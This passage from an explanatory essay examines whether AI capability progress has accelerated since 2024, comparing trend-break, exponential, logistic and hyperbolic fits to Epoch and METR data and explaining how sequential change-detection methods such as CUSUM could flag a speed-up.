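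On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. The reasoning models start with a jump and then improve two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the upward curves also predicted well, so the evidence for acceleration is clearer than the evidence for any one shape. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch reports that these broad conclusions hold under all four ways of preparing the data.

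The success of the reasoning split should be discounted somewhat. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have drawn a trend line for reasoning models, because none had been released. The category also relies on hindsight, since analysts separate these models from the rest partly because they turned out to be so good. The forecasts also overlap heavily. The period from June 2024 to April 2026 contains only three separate six-month windows, so a curve that did well in a few months can beat the alternatives on many forecasts.

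To check how secure each ranking is, Epoch drops one observation at a time, or a block of 10% of the days for daily data, and compares the curves again. A curve joins the "best-performing" set if it beats the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch calls this check approximate because it only shows which curves come close to the winner. It is not a formal test, and the set is not a confidence interval. The 5% is not a false-alarm rate, because dropping one record leaves the errors in the others unchanged, whereas a fresh set of measurements would change them all. In a series of 17 records, a single reversal is 6% of the trials, which is enough to admit a curve.

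The three measures that show a speed-up also cover overlapping subjects. METR's tasks are mostly software, Epoch's capabilities index includes many mathematics and coding benchmarks, and the third measure is entirely mathematics. Companies have focused their training on these fields, where computers can check answers, which makes reinforcement learning easier to apply. The agreement between the measures is therefore good evidence of faster progress in mathematics and programming, but much weaker evidence of faster progress in work that is hard to check.

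WeirdML V2 is an exception even though it is also a programming test. It allows only five submissions and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on such restricted conditions. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a speed-up might have gone undetected, and the result is weak evidence against a general acceleration.

### A new type of model or a new period?

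A break in time and a split between reasoning and non-reasoning models are different hypotheses. If the rate of progress changed in April 2024, perhaps because companies spent more or found better training data, every kind of frontier model should have improved faster from then on. If the split is right, non-reasoning models kept improving at the old rate, and the frontier sped up because reasoning models overtook them. Both hypotheses can fit the record scores equally well, but they predict different rates of improvement for non-reasoning models released after April 2024.

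The April 2024 break date doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause, even though the upper end of its interval, 19 August 2024, is before the first reasoning models. Epoch AI's first analysis forced the trend lines before and after the break to meet. But when Epoch AI drew separate trends for reasoning models and other models, using data from 1 September 2026, the reasoning trend was 4.7 points above the other on 12 September 2024. Extended backwards, these two lines cross in early February 2024. Fitting joined lines to a jump in September can therefore put the break months too early.

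The scores of non-reasoning models are a better reason for doubt. Epoch puts their average rate at 6 points a year, but they did not improve steadily. Their record score rose 0.3 points in the year before Claude 3 Opus came out in February 2024, and 11 points in the year after, ending with GPT-4.5. A line through the records from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5 climbs about 11 points a year, not far below the 14 of the reasoning models. The average is only 6 largely because GPT-4 had already scored high in March 2023. Non-reasoning models thus also appear to have sped up, which fits a change in the rate of progress over time better than a difference between model types alone. The evidence is limited because it comes from ten records and a starting point chosen after looking at the data.

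AI progress may have both sped up generally in early 2024 and jumped that autumn because of reasoning models. Epoch notes that the split between reasoning models and others is not clean. Within a few months, companies increased reinforcement learning, let models use more computing power per answer and trained them to write out their reasoning. These explanations are hard to separate with new data, because Epoch's simplified rule counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model and the comparison series of non-reasoning models ends in February 2025.

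### The trend since September 2024

In the later Epoch analysis, the frontier has risen in a straight line since the first reasoning models, at 14 points a year. The line is based on thirteen records, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. OpenAI set ten of them, so it is unclear how much of the speed-up was due to that one company. The rate is slightly lower than the 15.5 points a year in the first analysis, partly because the later analysis uses a separate line for reasoning models, which can start with a jump. The first analysis used joined lines, so any jump made the slope steeper.

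A steady 14 points a year fits a one-time change better than continuing acceleration. A further doubling that began in 2025 would probably be visible by now, given the detection times calculated earlier, but the data can't rule out a smaller or more recent change. By 1 September 2026, the trend had reached 165, but no model had beaten Claude Fable 5's 162.5. That gap is within the normal scatter, and it doesn't affect the fitted line, which uses only the models that set records.

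Epoch's prediction intervals combine 500 refits of the index with the scatter of the records around the trend line. For a record set in mid-November 2026, the 90% interval is about 164 to 174. If the rate of progress had doubled on the day Claude Fable 5 came out, the new trend would reach the top of that interval in mid-November, about five months after the release.

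## Can a short series tell exponential growth from logistic or hyperbolic growth?

A short series usually can't tell exponential growth from logistic or hyperbolic growth. Ten or fifteen readings can rule out a logistic curve that would already have levelled off or a hyperbolic curve that would already have reached infinity, but not a curve that departs from the exponential later. For the same reason, Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves could not rule out several upward curves. The choice of curve has little effect on a forecast for the next few months but a very large effect on one for the next five years.

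### Three curves

In the formulas below, H is the time horizon, t is the date, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data.

| Curve | Formula | Differential form | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | H = H₀·e^(kt) | dH/dt = kH | H doubles every (ln 2)/k years |
| Logistic | H = M/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))) | dH/dt = kH(1 − H/M) | H levels off at M |
| Hyperbola | H = A/(t_c − t)^q | dH/dt = q·A^(−1/q)·H^(1 + 1/q) | H becomes infinite at t_c |

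The logistic curve, or sigmoid, is S-shaped and grows fastest, in hours per year, at the inflection point t₀, where H is half the ceiling M. The hyperbola grows superexponentially, meaning its doubling time shrinks. With q = 1, every doubling takes half the time left before the blow-up, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. A larger q makes the approach to the blow-up less abrupt.

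Far below its ceiling, a logistic curve is almost exponential. Let E = M·e^(k(t − t₀)), which is an ordinary exponential. Rearranging the logistic formula gives

H = E·(1 − H/M)

The logistic curve is 1% below the exponential when H is 1% of the ceiling, and 10% below when H is 10% of the ceiling. Even at the inflection point it is only one doubling below, and an analyst can remove much of that gap by fitting a slightly slower exponential.

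For the hyperbola, let s be the time since some reference date and R the time from that date to the blow-up. Taking logarithms and expanding gives

ln H = constant + q·(s/R + s²/(2R²) + s³/(3R³) + …)

The first term in the brackets is exponential growth at the rate q/R. The next term, which is s/(2R) times as large, bends the curve upward. If the data run for a tenth of the way to the blow-up, the bend adds only 5% to the exponential term at the end of the series. Raising q and R in proportion keeps the growth rate fixed and makes the bend as small as desired. The exponential is therefore the limiting case of a logistic curve with an infinitely high ceiling and of a hyperbola with an infinitely distant blow-up, so no finite series can exclude every logistic curve or every hyperbola.

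### Ten readings with realistic noise

Suppose ten frontier models appear two months apart, starting at month 0. Each measured horizon has an independent error with a standard deviation of half a doubling, a factor of 1.4. This gives a 95% interval of a factor of two in each direction, which is typical of METR's intervals. The exponential, logistic and hyperbolic curves all pass through one hour at month 9 and are doubling every four months then. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 7.1 hours and reaches half of it at month 18. The hyperbola has q = 3 and goes to infinity shortly after month 26.

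| Month | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 minutes | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 6 | 35 minutes | 36 minutes | 37 minutes |
| 12 | 98 minutes | 101 minutes | 106 minutes |
| 18 | 3.6 hours | 4.8 hours | 9.0 hours |
| 24 | 5.5 hours | 13.5 hours | 420 hours |

The tenth reading arrives at month 18. If the true curve is logistic, growth has already reached the inflection point, yet an exponential that doubles every 4.2 months comes within 16% of all ten true values, and the typical likelihood ratio is only 1.3 in favour of the logistic. If the true curve is hyperbolic, the blow-up is still eight months away, and an exponential that doubles every 3.7 months comes within a factor of 1.4 of every true value. The typical likelihood ratio is then 3.5 in favour of the hyperbola, but the exponential would fit better than the true curve in about one sample in five.

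One or two more readings would distinguish the hyperbola from an exponential. The first raises the typical likelihood ratio to about 20, and the second raises it past 2,000. But the true horizons at those dates are 21 hours, near METR's 30-hour limit, and 65 hours, beyond it, so METR's measurements would fail just as they became informative. The logistic curve takes longer to distinguish. Its likelihood ratio passes 20 only at month 28, ten months after the inflection point, when the horizon has reached 88% of its ceiling.

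### Estimating a ceiling

Before the inflection point, the data only weakly constrain the height of the ceiling. In the early phase, M and t₀ affect H only through the product M·e^(−kt₀), so a higher ceiling with a later inflection gives almost the same values. If a series has reached 10% of its ceiling, doubling the ceiling while holding the early growth fixed would raise the latest value by only 5%. At the inflection point, the same change would raise it by 33%, which is still less than one standard deviation of the noise in the example.

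*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) reports simulations of this problem that Modis ran with Alain Debecker. They fitted about 35,000 logistic curves to artificial S-curve data, varying the noise and the share of the curve that the data covered. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half the curve's range, with errors below 10% on each point, the fit gives the ceiling to within 20% with 90% confidence. The rule therefore starts to apply at about the inflection point, and it requires measurements several times more precise than METR's.

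Logistic fits also tend to underestimate the ceiling. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) warns that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as their constraints allow, and that noisier data make this bias worse. Modis recommends repeating the fit with different weights on the data points and keeping the highest reasonable ceiling. Even so, a forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates turned out 18% too low ten years later. Modis also requires a reason to expect logistic growth, such as competition for a limited resource, unless the data already trace a large part of the S-curve.

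### A sigmoid that has already turned

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers chose an exponential for their original data. They report that it fitted 12 frontier models with an R² of at least 0.96, while a straight line in hours and a hyperbola fitted poorly. They avoided curves with more parameters because these risked overfitting, and they considered it essentially impossible to predict a sigmoid's plateau without some sign that growth was levelling off.

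Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) claim in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's time-horizon data already show a sign of logistic growth. They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison favors the sigmoid, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted the sigmoid by minimizing squared errors in minutes and judged both curves by the same measure, whereas METR's exponential minimizes errors in the logarithm. The difference matters because the horizons run from seconds to hours. A hundredfold error on GPT-2's two seconds adds about 11 to the sum of squares, but a 10% error on GPT-5's 137 minutes adds 188. The sigmoid fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models.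 The sigmoid also has three parameters to the exponential's two.

Later models provide a better test. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, which here comes two months before GPT-5. Half the ceiling should therefore be no more than GPT-5's measured time horizon plus the fitted curve's typical error of about 5 minutes. That is about 142 minutes, which puts the ceiling at no more than about 4.7 hours. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, at 4.8 hours on the same suite. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours on the newer suite, or about 8 hours on the old one if the difference between the suites is the same as for GPT-5. METR's intervals are too wide to formally reject an inflection in June 2025, but two records at or above the supposed ceiling are strong evidence against it.

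Ge and colleagues have a second model that passes this test. It multiplies a sigmoid for the base model by a sigmoid for reasoning, which applies only to models trained to reason. The base sigmoid has its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning sigmoid in June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattens. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR's chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. The chart therefore has no data from the period when the two forecasts differ enough to tell them apart.

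The theory behind the two-part model is less persuasive. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of staggered sigmoids can look roughly exponential for a long time before it levels off. But the logarithm of each sigmoid bends downwards, so the growth rate of their product can only fall, whereas METR's estimated doubling time has shortened since 2024. The fitted model can speed up because reasoning switches on partway through the series. Ge and colleagues accept that another breakthrough of that size would postpone the plateau, and that only knowledge of the field can show whether to expect such a breakthrough.

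### Four shapes for the same data

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, refitted METR's data with a Bayesian version of item response theory, which examiners use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions together. In Moss's model, the average difficulty of a task rises with the logarithm of the time people need for it, but tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty. Moss models AI ability as a smooth trend over time, with individual AI models falling above or below it.

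Moss tried four shapes for that trend: a straight line (exponential growth in the horizon), a quadratic, a power law and a curve that saturates. All four fitted the data up to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) about equally well, but their forecasts differ by years. The table gives the average predicted dates on which the 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years. Some forecasters use 125 years as a threshold for fully automated coding. The brackets show 95% credible intervals, which contain the date with 95% probability if the model and its prior assumptions are right.

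| Trend in ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |

The saturating curve almost never reaches either threshold. Each interval is also calculated on the assumption that its curve has the right shape, so an analyst who is unsure of the shape needs a much wider interval. Moss considers even the individual intervals too narrow, because the model treats the human task times as exact. Moss also tried a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date. The estimate of that date barely moved from the prior assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

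METR's staff replied that the older data, which go back to GPT-2 in 2019, would probably favour the straight line or a power law that bends slightly upwards. When Moss added the older models, the four scores were even closer together. The early models also produced a visible kink that no smooth curve followed well. Moss did not fit a broken line to the full data, so this comparison does not show whether a single change of rate would score better than all four smooth curves.

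Moss's scores are also a weaker test of the trend than they appear. They come from leave-one-out cross-validation, which in its usual form hides one result at a time and predicts it from the rest. If the hidden result is GPT-5's performance on one task, its results on all the other tasks already show its ability, so the shape of the long-run trend hardly affects the prediction. Hiding all of the latest models' results would test the trend itself, but with far fewer independent trials.

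Estimates also differ on the level of the curve. METR puts the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 42 minutes, while Moss's preferred definition gives about 5 minutes. A statistician who works with METR used another Bayesian model and got roughly twice METR's values for recent AI models. Moss's lower level delays the one-month date by about a year on the quadratic and 20 months on the straight line, but it does not help to choose between the two fits.

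A task's difficulty for AI may not rise evenly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans, which would distort the shape of the time-horizon trend. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve to this relationship using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and is close to linear in the logarithm of human time elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Steady improvement would make the horizon grow quickly between 2 and 30 minutes and more slowly after that, which could look like acceleration followed by the start of a plateau. Moss found little curvature in the same relationship, but Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted held-out results better than a straight line did.

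The frontier crossed most of that stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, and o1 in December 2024, with one of 39 minutes. The flat stretch may therefore account for part of the 2024 speed-up in METR's series. It can't account for the growth since then, which was all in the range where Nguyen and Fithian find the scale nearly straight. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled every three to four months, depending on how one adjusts for the change of suite.

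### Two hyperbolas

*Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, posted in August 2025 after METR measured GPT-5, reported that a hyperbola fitted much better than an exponential. The estimated blow-up date was 6 November 2025 with q = 1, 6 May 2026 with q = 2 and 15 November 2026 with q = 3.

A reader noticed that the post's author had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons but the exponential to their logarithms, then compared squared errors on the original scale. When the reader fitted both curves to the horizons, the exponential had a lower total error, 0.107 against 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. The exponential's advantage was larger when the reader fitted both to the logarithms. The author agreed and put a correction at the top of the post.

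The comparison that favored the exponential used only past data, but both sets of parameters can be checked against models that METR measured afterwards. The forecasts below count a month as 167 working hours, which reproduces GPT-5's measured horizon.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 3.9 hours | 5.6 hours |
| Hyperbola, q = 3 | 5.0 hours | 10 hours |
| Hyperbola, q = 2 | 6.4 hours | 21 hours |
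| Measured by METR | 4.8 hours | 12 hours (about 8 on the old suite) |

The q = 1 hyperbola has failed, because its blow-up date passed before Claude Opus 4.5 was released with a finite horizon. The q = 2 forecast for Claude Opus 4.6 looks too high. But the measured values lie between the exponential and the q = 3 hyperbola, and the errors are too large to choose between those two. The q = 3 curve implies a horizon of about 3,800 working hours, nearly two years of work, by 7 October 2026. METR's suite could not confirm a horizon that long, but a frontier model that failed many of the 30-hour tasks would refute it.

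*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* (2026) argues for a hyperbola on a different measure. METR's human testers also fail more often on longer tasks, so the post's author compares the success curves of people and models and defines the horizon as the task length at which the two curves cross. Below that length the model is more reliable than the testers. If each curve has the form log-odds of success = α + β·log₂ t, they cross at

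log₂ t = (α_human − α_model)/(β_model − β_human)

GPT-5's 50% horizon is 2.3 hours, but its success-rate curve crosses the human curve at a task length of about 4.5 hours. Measured by this crossing point, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, and a hyperbola fitted the data far better than an exponential.

Models' success rates have been falling less steeply with task length as the models improve, and the horizon blows up when a model's slope equals the human slope because the formula then divides by zero. That can happen while both of the model's parameters change at a steady pace, so it isn't evidence that progress is speeding up. The measure is also extremely sensitive to its inputs. Claude Opus 4.5 has a slope of −0.40 against −0.38 for people, which puts its horizon at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. Doubling the gap between the slopes would cut the horizon to about 15 months.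 If people's success rate on the 16-hour tasks were 50% instead of 22%, the horizon would be 36 minutes, slightly below the figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

The author recognizes the problem and calls for better human data, since METR itself doubts that its testers had enough incentive to finish long tasks. If people would succeed on 80% of the 16-hour tasks, the projected date for models to overtake people at every task length moves from September 2026 to April 2027. The measure is reasonable for comparing models with these testers, but it is a poor choice for detecting acceleration because small errors in the slopes produce huge changes in the horizon.

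### What the scores can settle

R² is the share of the variation in a series that a curve accounts for, and any smooth rising curve accounts for most of the variation in a series that rises steeply. In the ten-reading example without noise, an exponential fits the logistic curve with an R² of 0.994 and the hyperbola with an R² of 0.975. Both values are above the 0.96 that METR's researchers gave as a reason for choosing an exponential, even though both curves will soon stop looking exponential. A high R² shows that a straight line on a logarithmic scale fits better than a flat one, but not that it fits better than other rising curves.

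AIC and BIC can compare curves if they are computed for the same quantity. An analyst who fits one curve to log H and another to H must first add twice the sum of ln H to the AIC or BIC of the logarithmic fit. The 2025 post made an error of this kind, which a penalty for extra parameters would not have revealed.

Even a correct comparison can only use curvature that is already in the data. In the logistic example, the true logistic curve improves 2 ln L by about 0.5, apart from what it gains by fitting noise, while the penalty for its extra parameter is 2 points on AIC and 2.3 on BIC. AIC would pick the exponential about three times in four, even though growth has reached its inflection point. A preference for the exponential therefore means that the data do not yet justify another parameter, and it is not evidence that growth will stay exponential.

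The human-relative post compares the curves using Akaike weights, calculated from AIC with a correction for small samples. The weights measure each curve's relative support and add up to 1. For METR's ordinary 50% horizon, the exponential gets 0.55 and the hyperbola 0.45, a difference of only 0.4 in AIC. For the human-relative horizon, the exponential gets 0.01 and the hyperbola 0.99. Those results leave out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the author warns that they depend heavily on which models are included. Because the weights are relative, the best curve in the set can also get a large weight when every curve is wrong.

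Out-of-sample error is a better guide than in-sample fit, and within months it showed that the simple sigmoid forecast poorly. But a test on the next six months measures only short-range accuracy, and all the curves in Moss's analysis could pass it. Formal tests for explosive growth also work only if the bend is visible in the data. Choosing between long-range forecasts will require data from years ahead or from tasks longer than any in existing test suites.

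Forecasters therefore rely on arguments about mechanism. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* argues that an AI that succeeds at least 50% of the time on every task a human expert can do, however long, would have an infinite 50% horizon. If anyone builds such a system, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than any exponential.

The weak assumption is that success need not decline with task length. Suppose a model makes a fatal error at a constant rate of λ per hour of human work. It completes a task of length t with probability e^(−λt), and its 50% horizon is 0.69/λ. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so halving it at regular intervals gives exponential growth for as long as the halving continues. The horizon becomes infinite only if the error rate reaches zero. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes the similar objection that even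 people become less reliable as tasks get longer. An infinite horizon would require models to catch and repair practically all their mistakes on tasks of any length, and results from tasks under 30 hours cannot show whether they will.

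## How soon can a running monitor raise an alarm, and how often is it wrong?

The tests described so far are run once, on a finished series. A forecaster who wants early warning has to test again after every release, and so needs a method that accounts for repeated testing. On data about as noisy as Epoch's index, a good monitor would take roughly two to four quarters to flag a doubling of the rate of progress, if the forecaster accepts one false alarm every ten years. A monitor that raises alarms sooner will also raise more false ones.

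### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

Suppose an analyst knows the old rate and tests after every reading whether the average gain so far differs from it, using the usual 5% threshold of 1.96 standard errors. If the rate never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 5% after one test, 19% after ten and 37% after a hundred. The chance rises more slowly than it would for independent tests because these tests share most of their data, but it keeps rising for as long as the testing continues.

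*Monitoring Structural Change* (Chu, White and Stinchcombe, 1996) shows that an analyst who repeats a one-shot test each time new data arrive will eventually signal a nonexistent break with probability one. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm. Measured in standard errors, the largest excursions of a sum of random errors grow like √(2 ln ln n) after n readings. This growth is extremely slow but unbounded, so the sum eventually crosses any fixed threshold.

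### CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts

The standard solution comes from quality control. The statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, in 1954. Before monitoring starts, the analyst specifies the old rate and the new rate to look for. Each new reading then has a log-likelihood ratio z, which is positive if the reading fits the new rate better and negative if it fits the old one better. CUSUM updates a running score S:

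S = max(0, S + z)

The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold. While the old rate continues, z is negative on average, so S keeps falling back to zero. S climbs after a change because z is then positive on average. Resetting S at zero prevents years of ordinary readings from building up a deficit that later evidence would have to overcome. It also removes the need to choose a break date, because S always equals the log-likelihood ratio for the starting date that most favours a change.

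The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting dates instead of taking the largest. Its score R is also easy to update:

R = (1 + R)·e^z

For example, suppose an index gains 3.75 points a quarter, or 15 a year, and the analyst is looking for a doubling to 7.5. The quarterly gains are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. For a gain of x points,

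z = (3.75/2²)·(x − 5.625)

so any gain above the midpoint of 5.625 counts as evidence for the faster rate. The gains below are invented, and the rate doubles after the third quarter.

| Quarter | Gain | z | CUSUM score S | Shiryaev–Roberts score R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | −1.43 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 3.4 | −2.09 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 8.6 | 2.79 | 4.08 | 100 |

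With thresholds of 3.69 for S and 40 for R, both procedures raise an alarm in quarter 5, the second quarter at the new rate. The high reading in quarter 2 has no lasting effect because the next reading cancels it.

### How much delay a lower false-alarm rate costs

The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, the mean time until an alarm if the rate never changes. Xie, Zou and colleagues note in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) that run lengths are approximately exponentially distributed when the alarm threshold is high. A monitor with a ten-year average therefore has about a 10% chance of a false alarm in its first year and about a 50% chance within seven years.

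*Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2013) warns that the average can mislead if run lengths follow some other pattern. A useless rule that raises an alarm immediately half the time and after twenty years the other half also averages ten years.

Delay is harder to define because it depends on when the change happens and on the readings before it. No procedure has the shortest average delay for every possible change date, according to *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work. In 1971 Lorden proposed judging procedures by their worst case, meaning the average delay after the least favourable change date and earlier readings. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that occurs when S is zero.

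Lorden proved that if the average run length must be at least γ, the best achievable worst-case delay grows like

ln(γ)/I

where I is the information per observation, the average value of z after the change. For normal readings, I is the squared change in the mean divided by twice the variance. In the example, I = 3.75²/(2 × 2²) = 1.76 per quarter.

The proof that CUSUM achieves this rate treats it as many simultaneous tests, one starting at each possible date. While the old rate continues, the likelihood ratio from any fixed date has an average of 1, so its chance of ever reaching γ is at most 1/γ. Lorden showed that if each test has at most that chance of a false alarm, the first alarm from any of them takes at least γ observations on average. A CUSUM threshold of ln γ therefore guarantees the required run length. After the change, the log-likelihood ratio rises by an average of I per observation,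 so it takes about ln(γ)/I observations to reach the threshold. The harder part of Lorden's proof shows that no other procedure does better when γ is large. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure for any γ, provided the analyst sets the threshold to give exactly that run length.

One false alarm every ten years means γ = 40 quarters, and the formula gives a delay of 3.69/1.76, or 2.1 quarters. One every two years means γ = 8 quarters and a delay of 1.2 quarters. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of γ, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 1.3 quarters.

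The formula is an approximation for large γ, so the table compares it with a direct calculation of CUSUM's behaviour in this example.

| | One false alarm in ten years | One in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Delay from Lorden's formula | 2.1 quarters | 1.2 quarters |
| Actual delay with a threshold of ln γ | 2.8 quarters | 2.0 quarters |
| Actual average run length at that threshold | 47 years | 9 years |
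| Actual delay with the threshold set exactly | 2.0 quarters | 1.3 quarters |

The guaranteed threshold is much higher than necessary because it is calculated without allowing for how far S usually overshoots when it crosses. An analyst who knows the noise distribution can find a lower threshold by simulation and raise the alarm most of a quarter sooner.

The choice between CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts matters less than the threshold. Xie and colleagues report that both reach Lorden's rate. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) explains that Shiryaev–Roberts is optimal for a different measure, equal to the average delay for a change in the distant future. CUSUM suits someone who worries about a change at the worst possible moment.

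### Why two quarters is optimistic

The example assumes that the analyst knows the new rate. A CUSUM tuned to a doubling can still detect a 50% rise, but it takes 5.4 quarters on average, compared with 2.0 for a doubling, because the new average gain is exactly at the midpoint, where z is zero. Analysts who don't want to specify a new rate can use the best-fitting rate at each look, or average the likelihood ratio over a range of rates. Both approaches need a higher threshold, since a flexible alternative fits noise better. Bartroff and Tartakovsky give Lorden's bound for the best-fitting version. If the smallest rise of interest is 50%, that bound raises the threshold from 3.7 to about 6.4 for a ten-year run length, and the approximate delay for a doubling from 2.1 quarters to 3.7. They call the bound overly pessimistic in most cases, so the added delay is probably smaller.

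An error in the old rate does more damage. If the true rate is 18 points a year, the top of Epoch's 90% interval, but the analyst sets the monitor for 15, ordinary readings look like weak evidence of acceleration, and the average run length falls from ten years to about four.

The calculation also assumes that successive gains are independent, which is reasonable if every shock to progress is permanent. But if the errors are in the scores, a score that is too high raises one gain and lowers the next, which gives neighbouring gains a correlation of −0.5. Each gain also contains the errors of two scores, so if the standard deviation of 2 applies to the scores, as Epoch's recent intervals roughly imply, the standard deviation of a gain is 2.8. I in the formula then falls to 0.88, and the delay for one false alarm in ten years doubles to 4.2 quarters.

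Part of that loss is avoidable. Xie and colleagues describe a version of CUSUM for dependent data, which calculates the likelihood of each reading given all the earlier ones. It would allow for the low gain that measurement error makes likely after an unusually high score. But to use it, the analyst has to know how the readings depend on each other.

A CUSUM alarm alone also doesn't show whether progress jumped once or sped up. In the example, a one-off jump of 6 points on top of the usual 3.75 gives z = 3.87, which crosses the guaranteed threshold by itself. An alarm from a single large gain is therefore a reason to wait for the next few readings before calling it acceleration.

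### A detector built for AI data

Ho and colleagues ran the main simulations of such a monitor on AI benchmark data. They simulated models whose capability climbs at 0.55 units a year, the rate they had estimated for the real frontier, until a chosen date such as the start of 2027, after which it climbs several times faster for some or all of the models. Benchmark difficulty keeps rising at the old rate. In their illustrative settings, 600 models appear over ten years, the noise in capability has a standard deviation of 0.05 units (about 1.2 points on the public index), and each model is tested on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. They discard scores close to 0% or 100%.

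The detector estimates each model's capability using only the resulting benchmark scores. It then fits a broken line with an unknown break date, mainly to the frontier models, and reports an acceleration if the slope ratio exceeds a threshold. The paper does not say whether the simulations use the same threshold of 2 as the historical test.

At moderate noise, the detector flagged a doubling within two to three months when all models accelerated. Noise affected the delay most, as the earlier comparison with the waiting-time formula showed. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. This difference is small probably because the detector concentrates on the frontier, which the accelerating models soon take over.

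The detector's false-alarm rate of 38% is an average over simulations with no acceleration, and the rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Even if the detector caught every real acceleration, an alarm would be only 1/0.38, or 2.6, times as likely with an acceleration as without one, which is weak evidence. At the lowest false-alarm rate, it would be about 7 times as likely. Ho and colleagues accordingly recommend using the detector to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. Epoch's public summary of the paper says that the detector can "reliably detect" a doubling within two to three months but leaves out the false alarms, which makes it look more reliable than it is.

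Real data would also arrive more slowly. The illustrative settings produce roughly 15 record-setting models a year, compared with about six in reality, so two or three months of simulated data contain about as many new records as five to seven months of real data.

The detector found a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a twofold or eightfold one. Ho and colleagues don't explain this, but the delays were probably already close to the minimum. A fourfold acceleration should take about half as long to detect as a twofold one under the waiting-time formula for a known break date, and an eightfold one about a quarter as long, or under a month. But the detector needs several new records before it can fit a second slope, no matter how steep. A larger acceleration therefore can't shorten the delay much below the time those records take to arrive, though more noise can lengthen it.

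The form of the test probably contributes too. The detector doesn't account for the uncertainty in the slope ratio, which is very large when the second line is fitted to a few points. A record that is high by chance can push the ratio past 2 after a modest acceleration or none at all. By contrast, an eightfold rise is much stronger evidence than a doubling under a likelihood ratio test.

A stricter slope ratio would reduce false alarms, but the detector would miss many true doublings. If the threshold were 3, it would catch a true doubling only when noise exaggerated it, and more data would make detection less likely because the estimated ratio would settle near 2. It would be better to keep looking for a doubling and require stronger evidence for it. The waiting-time formula gives a rough estimate of the added delay if the 38% is treated as the false-alarm rate of a single test with 80%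 power. Cutting false alarms to 5% would lengthen the wait by about two-thirds, from two or three months to between three and five. Cutting them to 1% would roughly double the original wait. Both waits would be longer in practice because real records arrive more slowly.

Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and suggest borrowing from the literature on sequential testing. Epoch adds in its summary that a real acceleration may be gradual, whereas the simulations assume a single sharp break. A gradual acceleration would take longer to flag because the first readings after it began would be close to the old trend.

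### Monitoring a regression

Economists often want to know whether a fitted regression, such as a trend line, still holds as new data arrive. Chu and colleagues developed two procedures to check this. One tracks the accumulated forecast errors, and the other tracks how far the estimated coefficients move. Both raise an alarm when the result crosses a boundary that widens over time, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm near a chosen level, such as 5%, however long monitoring continues. By contrast, CUSUM with a fixed threshold will eventually raise a false alarm.

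For a running sum of independent errors, one suitable boundary after n readings is

√(7.78 + ln(n/m)) standard errors

where m is the number of readings in the initial calibration period. The threshold is 2.8 standard errors when monitoring begins and 2.9 once the series has doubled in length, compared with 1.96 for a single test. The chance of ever crossing it by accident, in either direction, is about 5%.

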